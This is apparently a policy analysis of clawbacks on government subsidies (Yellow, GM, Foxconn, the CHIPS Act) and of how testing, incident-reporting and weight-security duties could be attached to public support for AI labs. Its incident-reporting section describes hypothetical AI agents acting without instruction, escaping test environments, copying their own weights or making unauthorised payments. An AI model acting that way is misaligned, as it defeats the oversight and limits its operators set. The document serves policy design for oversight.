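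Yellow still repaid the Treasury the full $700 million in February 2024, plus more than $151 million in interest, as The Trucker's *Yellow pays back $700M CARES Act loan* reported. A Treasury official confirmed the repayment to Trucking Dive. Yellow owned a large network of freight terminals, and its bankruptcy raised almost $2 billion from selling real estate, more than the roughly $1.5 billion it had owed in March 2023. The government was among the first creditors paid, according to Transport Topics' *Yellow Repays $700M COVID-Era Treasury Loan Plus Interest*.

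So a government can recover its money from a bankrupt company if it has a claim on valuable property. Rhode Island fared worse with a company that the retired baseball player Curt Schilling promised would create 450 jobs. The American Prospect reported that the company went bankrupt two years later and the state had to seek repayment alongside the other creditors. Grants usually come without collateral, so a government that tries to claw one back from a bankrupt company may have to do the same.

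Yellow is weaker evidence about conditions on a company's behaviour. It owed the money whether or not it had obeyed the limits on pay and job cuts, and the Treasury got its money back because the loan was secured. Repayment also didn't achieve what the loan was for. If Yellow really was critical to national security, the $851 million repayment didn't make up for losing the company three years after the rescue.

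### Which features go with actual recovery?

The table compares what each government had paid when the company fell short with what it got back.

| Company | Already paid | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Ohio | $60.3 million | $28 million ordered, plus $12 million in local spending |
| Dell, North Carolina | About $33.5 million | About $27.5 million |
| Evergreen Solar, Massachusetts | $21 million | $3 million expected |
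| Foxconn, Wisconsin state credits | Nothing | Nothing to recover |
| Yellow, US Treasury | $700 million | $700 million, plus interest |

The evidence is strongest for paying companies only after they deliver. Wisconsin would have had to claw back a huge sum if it had paid Foxconn at the start, and North Carolina would have lost many times more if Dell had received its whole package. This supports the CHIPS Act's practice of paying companies as they reach milestones.

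Clawbacks also depend on the company having money or property to recover. Governments often neglect this when they give the subsidy, which is costly because indebted companies have been found to miss their targets more often. Being able to pay is not enough, though, since GM and Dell could both have repaid in full and neither did.

A breach is easier to prove when the trigger is something officials can count. Nobody could dispute that Lordstown had closed, and the Mount Pleasant payments are based on a property valuation. But Foxconn and WEDC reached very different totals for the same workforce, and Texas kept some targets while changing what counted as a job. A countable trigger therefore works best if the contract also specifies who counts, what definition they use, and how much the company owes after a breach. Ohio had a clear trigger but an open-ended penalty, so the bargaining was over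 the penalty.

Having an enforcer separate from the agency that gave the money is a plausible idea, but it has barely been tested. Jensen and Thrall recommend it because an official who announced a deal as a success looks bad when it fails. In Ohio, Attorney General Yost's public demand may have raised the settlement, since the governor had at first shown little interest in a refund. But Yost couldn't order GM to pay. The authority that had granted the credits decided what to accept, and nobody knows what it would have accepted without him. The CHIPS Act doesn't separate enforcement from grant-making either.

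All of these lessons come from a few cases that became well known because something went wrong. No survey of state programmes records what every company owed and what it repaid, so the average recovery rate is unknown. The sums are also small compared with CHIPS Act awards. The $28 million that Ohio demanded from GM was the largest state clawback Good Jobs First could find in 2020, and Intel's award is about 280 times as large.

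## What public support for AI companies could carry such conditions?

A government can attach conditions only to support that a company wants and can receive. AI companies already benefit from federal tax breaks, and OpenAI has asked for more support. But tax breaks come without a negotiated agreement, and CHIPS research money has gone to firms close to the industry that don't train the leading models. Holding a large AI lab to safety duties in return for public money would therefore probably take a new law.

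### What has OpenAI asked for?

In October 2025, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House's science office to work with Congress on extending the tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, AI data centres, grid equipment such as transformers, and the chip industry's suppliers. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, for example where Chinese competition distorts the market in copper or rare earths.

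The credit could become expensive. Lehane put the planned investment in OpenAI's Stargate data centres at more than $400 billion over three years. At the current rate of 35 percent, every $100 billion of qualifying spending would cost the government $35 billion, almost as much as the CHIPS manufacturing fund. If $400 billion of this investment qualified, the credit would cost $140 billion.

A subsidy that large would give the government a lot of leverage, but the credit's existing clawback would be almost useless against an AI lab. It applies when the claimant expands chipmaking in China or another country of concern, which a lab that owns no chip plants is very unlikely to do. Congress would have to write new conditions into the extension.

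The credit might also go to a data centre's owner instead of the AI company that uses it. The owner of a building or machine normally claims an investment credit, and OpenAI rents much of its computing power. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a critic of the company, cited a report that OpenAI had benefited from almost $100 billion that its partners borrowed to build data centres. If Oracle owned a data centre and claimed the credit, a condition on the claimant and its affiliates would bind Oracle but not its customer OpenAI. Congress could fix this by giving the credit only to owners whose tenants accept the safety duties.

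Some existing public support reaches AI companies only indirectly, through their suppliers. According to AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, the government backed a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. Conditions in a loan to a power company don't automatically bind the company that buys the power.

A July 2025 tax law already helps anyone who buys data-centre equipment by letting them deduct the full cost at once. A profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers can reduce its taxable profit by $10 billion in the first year instead of spreading the deduction over several years. It pays less tax now and more later, so the benefit is much smaller than a tax credit for the same purchase. Companies claim the deduction on their tax returns without signing an agreement in which an agency could set safety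 terms.

### Did OpenAI ask for a bailout?

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in an interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, to help finance the chips in data centres. When asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly". Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, so lenders charge less interest.

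After a public outcry, she said the word had "muddied the point", according to an earlier letter from Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 6 November that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout of AI". He argued that if one of the country's several leading labs failed, the others would take its place.

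Altman repeated the request for a tax credit the next day, Business Day (2025) reported, and said that rebuilding American industry would help everyone in the sector. Warren also pointed out that he had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not for the AI industry as a whole.

Altman's position is consistent because a credit pays part of the cost of every qualifying project, including the successful ones, while a guarantee costs the government little unless the borrower fails. If the borrower does fail, the guarantee may cost a great deal.

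Tax credits and loan guarantees also differ in how well they can support a clawback. If a lab breaks a condition on a tax credit, the Treasury can demand the credit back. With a loan guarantee, the lab gets a cheaper loan from a private lender but no government money, so the government has no payment to recover. The government could threaten to cancel the guarantee, but that would punish the lender for the lab's breach, and lenders would put little value on a guarantee that might be cancelled this way. A guarantee would therefore need a separate penalty, such as a fee that rises after a breach.

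It is uncertain whether the government would let a large lab fail. A few weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession", as the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* noted. He did not propose a rescue, but governments usually justify rescues with that kind of argument.

Warren estimated that OpenAI's spending commitments, about $1.4 trillion over eight years, exceeded its expected revenue by up to $300 billion. This figure is rough because it leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, which would shrink the gap. But it also assumes that OpenAI could spend all its revenue on these commitments, although the company has to pay staff and other costs.

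### Would a public stake in the labs help?

Altman has also proposed that the labs give something to the government. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that he first raised the idea with President Trump in 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. In June Trump told reporters that his team would look into it.

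SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reported that by July OpenAI was discussing a 5 percent government stake, worth nearly $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation. Altman wanted every American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. No other developer had said whether it would take part, and Anthropic was reportedly not involved in the talks. Creating the fund would probably require an act of Congress.

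Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public fund to hold 50 percent of the top AI companies, with board seats and votes, according to Quartz. Defenders of public stakes say taxpayers should get a return on federal support. Critics say stakes distort competition and reward companies with political connections. Foreign governments might also distrust American AI companies, as the United States distrusted the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

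A donated stake would be a poor basis for a clawback because the lab would be giving the government shares, leaving no public money to demand back if the lab broke a promise. The government could influence the lab through votes, as in Sanders's plan, or through a "golden share" like the one it holds in U.S. Steel, which gives it a veto over decisions such as plant closures. A golden share in a lab could include a veto over releasing a model. This would give the government much more direct control than a clawback, and it would have to judge each release itself.

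Warren worries that a government with a financial stake in a lab would have a reason to rescue it and to regulate its safety less strictly. The government's stake in Intel creates the same conflict, but the main rule it has to enforce there concerns chip plants abroad. If it held shares in an AI lab, delaying an unsafe model could directly reduce their value.

### Which AI-related firms already receive CHIPS money?

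In June 2026 Commerce signed a $500 million research award with SandboxAQ, a company that uses AI and physics simulation to find new materials. The award will fund work on four products for the chip industry, including magnets without rare earths and replacements for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. In return, the government receives a minority stake that gives it no control, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ*. Skadden's *SandboxAQ Announces Agreement With US Department of Commerce* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised the company, describes the stake as non-voting.

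The Commerce Department also plans to fund companies that make AI hardware. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* (2026) listed $874 million for work on technologies such as faster memory and optical links between AI processors. The largest share, up to $300 million, would go to GlobalFoundries. Commerce must still complete its checks before making final awards, and it will take a stake in each company. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* reported that Commerce has also signed letters of intent for $2 billion with nine quantum computing companies.

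None of these companies is an AI lab. SandboxAQ's models search for molecules, and chip companies like GlobalFoundries supply hardware. The awards are still relevant to AI labs because they show that Commerce can negotiate directly with AI firms and obtain more than a promise to do the research. The law firm Covington (2025) described possible demands for equity, royalties or revenue sharing as a departure from earlier CHIPS programmes.

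### Who wants conditions on AI support?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has published the most detailed proposal. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* calls for automatic clawbacks, proportional to the breach, on every kind of federal help for data centres, from grants and tax breaks to faster permits. Officials would verify compliance rather than take a company's word for it, for example by checking job claims against wage records from unemployment insurance. A company that repeatedly broke the terms would have to repay the money with interest and could not get support again.

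These terms are stricter than the CHIPS Act's, particularly on interest and joint ventures. AI Now would enforce them against the parent company and all its subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures. They would still not cover a lab that only rents the data centre.

The Technology Clawback is only a partial precedent, although AI Now cites it as a strong example of enforcement. It is neither proportional nor automatic, and the rule doesn't provide for independent verification. AI Now also quotes the weaker wording of NIST's preamble instead of the binding text.

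The law professor Andrew Leahey makes a more modest proposal in *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). He does not object to industrial policy itself, but he wants companies to repay support if promised jobs or local benefits don't appear. He would also require them to report their energy use and disclose any state and local tax deals that overlap with the federal help.

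Both proposals deal with the effects of data centres on the people who live near them, work in them or pay for the electricity grid. AI Now's conditions would ban diesel generators, limit executive pay, require monthly reports on water and energy, and make data centres cover all the costs of serving them. None concerns what a model can do or how a lab tests it. Warren asked whether OpenAI would share any gains from public support with taxpayers, which is also a financial condition. These proposals do not apply the CHIPS design to model safety, though a less prominent one may.

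That may be partly because they are meant to solve a different problem. A town can object to a data centre's water use whether or not the models trained there are dangerous. Their enforcement ideas could still be useful for safety, particularly independent verification and penalties that reach the parent company.

### Who opposes the support or the conditions?

AI Now would prefer to end the subsidies. It wants Congress to repeal tax incentives for AI firms first, and it warns against using its proposed conditions to justify new funding. It also argues that a bailout has already begun, citing tax breaks, federal purchases of AI and help with foreign sales. But it defines a bailout as support to prevent a collapse, and most of these measures help companies grow, so "subsidy" is probably a better word.

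The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, opposes rescuing AI companies after a crash. Matthew Scherer, who wrote its report, argued that the industry is not vital to the economy and that a failed tech company would not spread losses the way a failed bank does. He also warned that bailouts encourage companies to take excessive risks. If a crash hurt the wider economy, he would address the damage with other policies.

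Scherer's own figures show why a government might ignore this advice. In March 2026, eight American tech companies made up 36 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and roughly 60 percent of Americans owned stock. He concluded that a market crash would probably do more economic damage than ever before. The government could help households directly instead of rescuing a lab, but the political pressure for a rescue would be strong.

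If Scherer or Sacks is right that a failed lab needs no rescue, conditions on rescue money would have no role, and safety duties would have to come from ordinary regulation. Opponents of bailouts still have reason to want such conditions drafted in advance. Scherer complained that the 2008 rescues gave companies very favourable terms with little public input, and officials with only a few days to save a lab are unlikely to write good safety terms from scratch.

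Another objection is that strict conditions drive companies away. Some American states feared the same of clawbacks on job subsidies. The risk depends on how much the company needs the money. A $500 million award is about 0.06 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, so a lab of that size could easily turn it down if the terms restricted its main products. Refusing a tax credit worth tens of billions of dollars would be much harder, especially if rivals accepted one. A lab about to run out of money would probably accept almost any terms.

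### What could Commerce require without a new law?

Commerce already has broad power to set terms in its research awards. It makes these awards through "other transaction agreements", which it negotiates individually and which avoid many of the usual rules for federal grants and purchases. In its published requirements, NIST promises to add restrictions that protect economic and national security, and terms that address the risks of a particular applicant. If a recipient breaks the agreement, Commerce can suspend payments, end the award or require the return of funds.

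Commerce could probably write a safety duty and a clawback into a research award to an AI company if it could connect the duty to the award's security aims. Some existing terms are similar. A company with a research project must tell NIST about certain events, such as a breach of nonpublic data or the discovery that someone is using the new technology for military purposes, and NIST can then change or end the award. A duty to report a serious incident with an AI model would work in much the same way.

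The research awards also bar the owner of an invention made with the award money from selling it to a foreign adversary, and allow licensing to one only under limited exceptions. This restriction is narrower than the Technology Clawback, which covers sensitive technology that a recipient developed with its own money.

The main obstacle is that the research money is for chips. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026) excludes general uses of AI that aren't directly related to microelectronics research. A lab could not get an award just to train its next chatbot, but it might get one to design a more efficient AI chip.

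Under an April 2026 amendment to the programme, Commerce may invest in a whole company instead of funding a specific project, as long as the company does research that strengthens the American chip industry. An AI lab that designs its own chips might qualify. Company-wide safety duties would also fit this kind of award more naturally, because the government would be backing the whole business.

Even then, the safety duties would exist only in a contract. A later Secretary and the company could agree to delete them, as Commerce and Intel did with Intel's milestones. Duties in a statute would be harder to remove, and most other forms of support would need a statute anyway:

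| Form of support | Status | What safety duties for a lab would need |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS research award | Available for work related to chips | A term in the contract |
| Immediate deduction for data-centre equipment | In force | A new law |
| Chip tax credit for AI servers and data centres | Requested by OpenAI in October 2025 | A new law, which could extend the credit and add the duties |
| Loans or guarantees for suppliers | Possible under some existing programmes | Terms that the lab also signs |
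| Public fund that owns shares in labs | Under discussion in July 2026 | Probably a new law, or voting rights |
| Rescue of a failing lab | Ruled out by Sacks in November 2025 | Probably a new law, as in the pandemic |

Congress could also leave the details to an agency, as it did with the expansion ban. But it would need to specify the duty and the penalty clearly enough that the agency and the lab couldn't agree to terms that made them meaningless.

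### Can a condition restrict what a lab says?

The Constitution limits conditions on speech even when Congress writes them. The leading case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. Congress had offered money to groups that fought HIV and AIDS abroad. It barred them from using the money to promote prostitution and required most of them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups objected to the policy requirement because it could alienate the people they were trying to help.

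The Court struck down the required policy by six votes to two. It held that Congress may decide which activities its money pays for, but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. The policy did control that speech, the Court reasoned, because a group can't oppose prostitution when it spends federal money and then take a neutral position when it spends its own. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the government may choose partners who share its goals. The majority admitted that the line is hard to draw, since Congress could try to define any programme broadly enough to include the condition.

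This limit would have little effect on a rule like the expansion ban. That ban reaches far beyond the subsidised factory, but it restricts building chip plants, which isn't speech. A duty to protect a model's files from theft would probably be safe for the same reason. Most duties to test models would probably be safe too, although a lab might argue that publishing a model is speech and that the government can't delay it.

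Suppose the government subsidises a lab's data centre in Ohio, and the lab also trains models in Texas with its own money. Courts would probably uphold a condition that the lab secure its models at both sites. They would probably strike down a condition that it publicly endorse the government's view of AI risk, or a ban on using its own money to lobby against AI laws.

A duty to publish a safety report on the Texas models is harder to judge because the government would be compelling the lab to speak about work the government had not funded. A confidential report limited to facts, such as test results, would be easier to defend than a public statement of opinion. Congress could also reduce the legal risk by placing the reporting duty in a general law for all large labs and using the subsidy agreement only to add a penalty for breaking it. Labs could still challenge the general law as compelled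 speech, but they could no longer argue that the government was using a subsidy to make them speak.

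## Which safety obligations could be written like the expansion limit?

Congress could write at least four safety obligations for a subsidised AI lab much as it wrote the ban on expanding chip plants in China. The lab would have to notify the government before a very large training run, let an outside evaluator test each new model before release, report serious incidents within a deadline, and keep its model weights away from foreign entities of concern. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. An official could check compliance from dates, quantities and names, without judging how dangerous a model is.

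A duty to protect model weights from theft fits the expansion limit's design less well, because compliance depends partly on judgement. A duty to keep a model "safe" or "aligned" (acting as its developers intend) doesn't fit yet, because researchers have no agreed way to measure either quality.

The duties that are easy to check reduce harm only indirectly. A lab could give notice on time, let the evaluator in for the full period and then release a dangerous model. The expansion ban has a similar weakness, since it limits how much a plant grows but not how advanced its chips are.

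### How do the parts of the expansion limit carry over?

| Part | Chip plants | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Adding capacity in a country of concern | Deploying a model before an outside evaluator has had access to it |
| Recorded baseline | Each plant's capacity, as written in the agreement | The lab's existing models and the computation used to train each one |
| Number | 5 percent growth | For example, 30 days of access |
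| Affiliates | Companies linked by 80 percent ownership | Companies under common control, and partners that host the models |
| Term | Ten years from the award | A fixed term that starts with the preliminary agreement |
| Notice | Before the transaction | Before a training run or a release |

The baseline matters because labs update their models constantly, just as chipmakers replace their machines. Testing every update could delay a bug fix by weeks, but exempting every update would let a lab release a much more capable model under an old name. The chip rule allows growth up to a total of 5 percent, and a similar running total would work for models. Suppose a lab used 200 units of computation to train a model, and its agreement exempts updates until together they add 5 percent, or 10 units. If the lab makes three updates of 4 units each, the first two need no test, but the third brings the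 total to 12, so the lab has to submit the model for a new test.

The 80 percent ownership test would be too narrow for AI, because a cloud company can host a lab's model and sell access to it without owning any of the lab. An AI condition should apply to every company under common control with the lab, and should also stop the lab from letting an outside partner do anything the lab is forbidden to do.

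The starting date would need to change too. The expansion limit takes effect only with the final award, which in Intel's case came eight months after the preliminary terms. A gap like that usually does limited harm with chip plants, but an AI lab could train and release a new model in eight months. The lab's duties should start when it signs the preliminary terms and lapse if it never gets the money.

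Advance notice would be at least as useful for AI as it is for chips, because a lab can cancel a release but can't recall weights that other people have already copied. Draft AI legislation already contains a similar notice duty. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let labs agree to delay a risky model without breaking antitrust law if they first notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the delay. The government would keep these notices secret so that labs could be candid.

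### Which breaches could the government detect?

The table ranks the candidate duties, starting with those whose breach is easiest to observe. A breach can be hard to find even if it is simple to prove once found.

| Duty | What would prove a breach | How the government might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | The dates of access and release | The launch is public, unless the lab only uses the model internally |
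| Notice before a large training run | Computing records and the date of the notice | Records from the data centre's owner |
| Incident reports | The dates of discovery and report | Complaints from victims outside the lab |
| No transfer of weights | A copy in the hands of a foreign entity of concern | Intelligence work or a whistleblower |
| Security standard | An inspection, with some judgement | The inspection, or a theft |
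| "Safe" or "aligned" model | No agreed proof | Harm that has already happened |

#### Notice before a large training run

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 and in June 2026 signed one that creates a voluntary framework instead (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

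Computation is probably the closest thing in AI to a chip plant's floor space. A lab can calculate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

But nobody outside a data centre can easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so the government would need records from the lab and from whoever owns the chips. The condition would also have to count all stages of training together, or a lab could split one large run into several that each stay below the limit.

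#### Outside testing before release

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners. A binding condition would need to make this maximum a minimum, because a lab could comply with the order by giving access for only one afternoon.

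The order also states that its section on early access does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. This limits what agencies may do under the order, but it doesn't stop Congress from attaching a testing duty to a subsidy.

The contract would have to specify what access means. An evaluator who can only type questions into a chat window learns much less than one who can run the model without its safeguards and read a log of everything it did. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), told the Associated Press that if an agent books a flight, an evaluator who checks only the final booking could miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

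#### Incident reports

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes an incident report, a formal notice to a designated authority, from the continuous exchange of safety information among labs, researchers and governments. A clawback could enforce incident reports because they have a deadline and an addressee. It would be much harder to prove that a lab had shared too little in general.

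A reporting duty also needs a definition of an incident. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published one, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They call it an "SI control incident", using the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". An incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions. The agencies also defined a near-miss and asked companies to report both, but reporting is voluntary.

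A contract could adopt this definition, though the word "significant" would cause disputes, which can last for years. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, pointed out that a 2022 law on cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. A safer contract would list specific events, such as an agent gaining access to a computer outside the lab, sending an unauthorised payment or copying its own weights.

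It also matters when the clock starts. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment on 3 March, the staff notice on 10 March, and the lab has 72 hours to report. If the clock starts at the breakout, the lab is in breach before it knows about the incident. If the clock starts at discovery, the report is due on 13 March, but a lab that monitors its agents badly will have fewer incidents to report. To address this, the agreement could start the clock at discovery and require the lab to keep tamper-resistant logs, which the October guidance also recommends. The lab should lose money only for failing to report, because a penalty for the incident itself would give it a reason to stay silent.

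#### No transfer of weights to a foreign entity of concern

This duty could reuse much of the Technology Clawback, including its definition of a foreign entity of concern. It would also need the chip rule's exception for a company's own staff. Otherwise, a Chinese engineer who works for the lab in California might count as a forbidden recipient while visiting family in Shanghai.

A transfer is easy to define but, like joint research, hard to detect. Even an honest lab could have trouble checking who it is dealing with. One commenter on the chip rule warned NIST that China can easily create small research organisations that look independent and are "challenging to track". The commenter added that the government would need more resources to keep its lists current.

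The contract would have to settle two other matters:

- *Open models.* Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, including Chinese companies. If publication counts as a transfer, the condition bans a subsidised lab from releasing open models. If it doesn't, a lab that wants to share its weights with a Chinese company can simply publish them.
- *Copying by questioning.* A rival can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which developers call distillation. Latta's draft lists this as a security risk alongside copying the weights. A ban on transferring weights wouldn't cover it, and a lab often can't tell a distiller from a busy customer.

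#### Meeting a security standard

A rule against transferring model weights wouldn't cover theft, so the government would need to impose a separate duty on the lab to guard them. Part of this duty is easy to check. The October guidance recommends giving each user and agent only the access they need, limiting agents' network connections to an approved list, and confirming that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting after an incident. An inspector could test each of these in a few days.

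But a lab could pass every item and still lose its weights to a skilled foreign intelligence service, while a careless lab might avoid theft by luck. Whether a theft occurred therefore wouldn't prove whether the lab had met the standard. The government could avoid having to judge compliance by making the lab pay after any theft, whatever its precautions. That rule would be simple to apply, but it would encourage labs to hide thefts that the government urgently needs to know about. A list of precautions with regular outside inspections is probably better, even though the list would need frequent updates.

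#### Keeping a model safe or aligned

This duty is the least suited to a clawback, although most people would want it more than any of the others. Khan found that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. She also noted that there is no accepted way to measure a loss of control over a model or a model's progress towards improving itself. The Secretary of Commerce would have to use evidence that experts interpret differently to decide whether a lab owed billions of dollars.

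Latta's draft, one attempt to define the danger in legislation, covers AI that could "substantially facilitate" the development of a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or "substantially reduce" people's ability to monitor it or shut it down. This wording is adequate for letting labs cooperate on safety, which is the draft's purpose, because labs do little harm by being somewhat too cautious. It would be much too loose to trigger a large penalty.

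A compromise is to require the lab to write its own safety policy and penalise it for breaking that policy. An auditor can check whether the lab ran the tests it promised. But a lab could reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less, so the agreement would have to set minimum requirements for the policy.

### What might a clause look like?

The clause below is an illustration written for this discussion. It does not come from any bill or contract.

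> *Illustration: testing before deployment*
>
> 1. Neither the recipient nor a related entity may deploy a covered model, or let anyone else deploy it, until the government has had 45 days' written notice and the evaluator has had 30 days of working access.
> 2. A covered model is any model that the recipient or a related entity has trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting all stages of training. After the evaluator's 30 days, updates are exempt until they add more than 5 percent to that total.
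> 3. Deploying a model means using it for any purpose except testing it or training it further.
> 4. Once both periods have ended, the recipient may deploy the model even if the evaluator has not finished.

The agreement would also name the evaluator and list what working access includes. It would define a related entity by control, as the chip rule does for the Technology Clawback.

#### A late notice

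Suppose a lab plans to launch a model on 1 June 2028. It should notify the government by 17 April but forgets until 27 April. The evaluator gets access on 2 May, so its 30 days end on 1 June as planned, but the 45 days of notice now end on 11 June.

The lab breaks the clause if it launches on 1 June but not if it waits until 11 June, and the government can prove a breach from the dates of the notice and the launch. The late notice itself only delays the launch. As in the chip procedure, the lab can still change its plan and keep its award, so a clerical error doesn't put all the money at risk.

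#### A model that never goes on sale

Suppose the lab lets 2,000 of its engineers use a new model to write software and run experiments, but never sells it. A duty that applied only to public releases wouldn't cover this. Internal use can still be dangerous, and the October guidance on incidents is mainly for organisations that are training or testing agents. Under the illustrative clause, an engineer who writes product code with the model is using it for something other than testing, so the lab has deployed it. Using the model to help build its successor would also count as deployment.

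This breach is much harder to detect than an early launch, and the lab might claim that all 2,000 engineers were testers. The agreement would have to let the evaluator inspect usage logs and could cap the number of testers.

#### A model deployed through an affiliate

Finally, suppose the lab licenses the untested model to a joint venture, 60 percent of which it owns, and the venture sells access abroad. The expansion ban's 80 percent test would not cover the venture. The illustrative clause covers the venture if the lab controls it. The clause also covers a cloud company that the lab doesn't control, because the lab may not "let anyone else deploy" the model.

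Before training reaches 10²⁶ operations, a determined lab could still sell the model to an unrelated company that finishes the training. The drafters could close this gap by treating any sale or licence of an unfinished model as deployment.

#### What if the evaluator finds a danger?

Under the fourth paragraph of the clause, the lab can release the model whatever the evaluator finds. OpenAI's June proposal works similarly. According to Khan, it would make a government evaluation mandatory, but the evaluator couldn't block a release, and a lab could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by the deadline. She concluded that such a requirement is only as strong as the evaluator's capacity. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

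A power to block a release would do more for safety, but the government would then have to decide what counts as failing, and so would again have to measure safety. As a middle course, it could require the lab to answer the evaluator's findings in writing before release. An official can check whether the lab has answered, and the lab would find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the danger.

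### Would a threshold last ten years?

AI thresholds go out of date much faster than chip thresholds. In July 2025 the best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5 percent. By September 2026 it was 97.6 percent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet. Epoch AI, the organisation behind the test, corrected the problem set between those dates, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the rise is still very large.

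Suppose an agreement signed in July 2025 had required outside testing for any model that scored above 50 percent. No model would have qualified then. Fourteen months later, the best model scored nearly twice the threshold, and the first review on the CHIPS Act's two-year schedule would still have been ten months away. Once cheap models could also score above 50 percent, the lab would have to put even minor products through a 30-day test, and the evaluator would have less time for dangerous models.

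A threshold based on computation can fail in the opposite direction, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed fell by half every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take about 10²³ after ten years. The lab could then train an equally dangerous model with about a thousandth of the threshold amount, and would not have to test it.

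Periodic review would help, but two years between reviews is too long, and an agency can neglect them. A better rule would make the exemption for smaller models expire every six months unless the agency renews it. If the agency did nothing, every model would need a test, so the labs would press the agency to do the review. The agency would also need the power to tighten the threshold, whereas the CHIPS Act's review of legacy chips can only loosen the ban.

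Khan warned that an agency that updates its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. She wanted binding requirements to go through public notice and comment, which makes such influence harder but would be difficult to complete every six months. Congress might let the agency tighten a threshold quickly but require notice and comment to loosen it.

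Trump's June order instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are advanced enough to be covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA can change these tests whenever it needs to. But a lab can't obey a secret threshold on its own, so a clawback could apply only after the government had told the lab that a particular model was covered. Similarly, under the Technology Clawback, the Secretary must tell recipients which technologies are sensitive before they can break the ban.

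A subsidised lab might not need a threshold for testing. It could notify the government of every new model, and the evaluator could choose which ones to test within the 30 days. The expansion limit needs a numerical threshold because Commerce can't examine every machine a chipmaker installs, but a lab releases far fewer models. The evaluator would have to choose well, and the lab would be less certain of its launch dates.

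These problems affect the thresholds more than the ten-year term. A duty to give an evaluator 30 days of access could still make sense in 2036, even if nobody can predict what the evaluator will test. Congress could set the duty for ten years and leave the threshold to a regulation that changes often.

### Who could check that a lab complies?

The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Like the CHIPS Program Office, it is part of NIST. In January, NIST (2026) described the center's role as facilitating testing and research on commercial AI systems. The center relies on labs to cooperate, and the June order gave it no power to demand a model or stop a release.

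The centre also had no statutory basis when a House committee advanced a bill to write it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An agreement with a subsidised lab could give the centre a contractual right of access, but a future administration could still shrink or close the centre.

The centre is weak. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computers. A new director was hired and fired within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has lost other staff and stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

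Its independence is in doubt too. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress its findings, while others think the move could bring it more influence and money.

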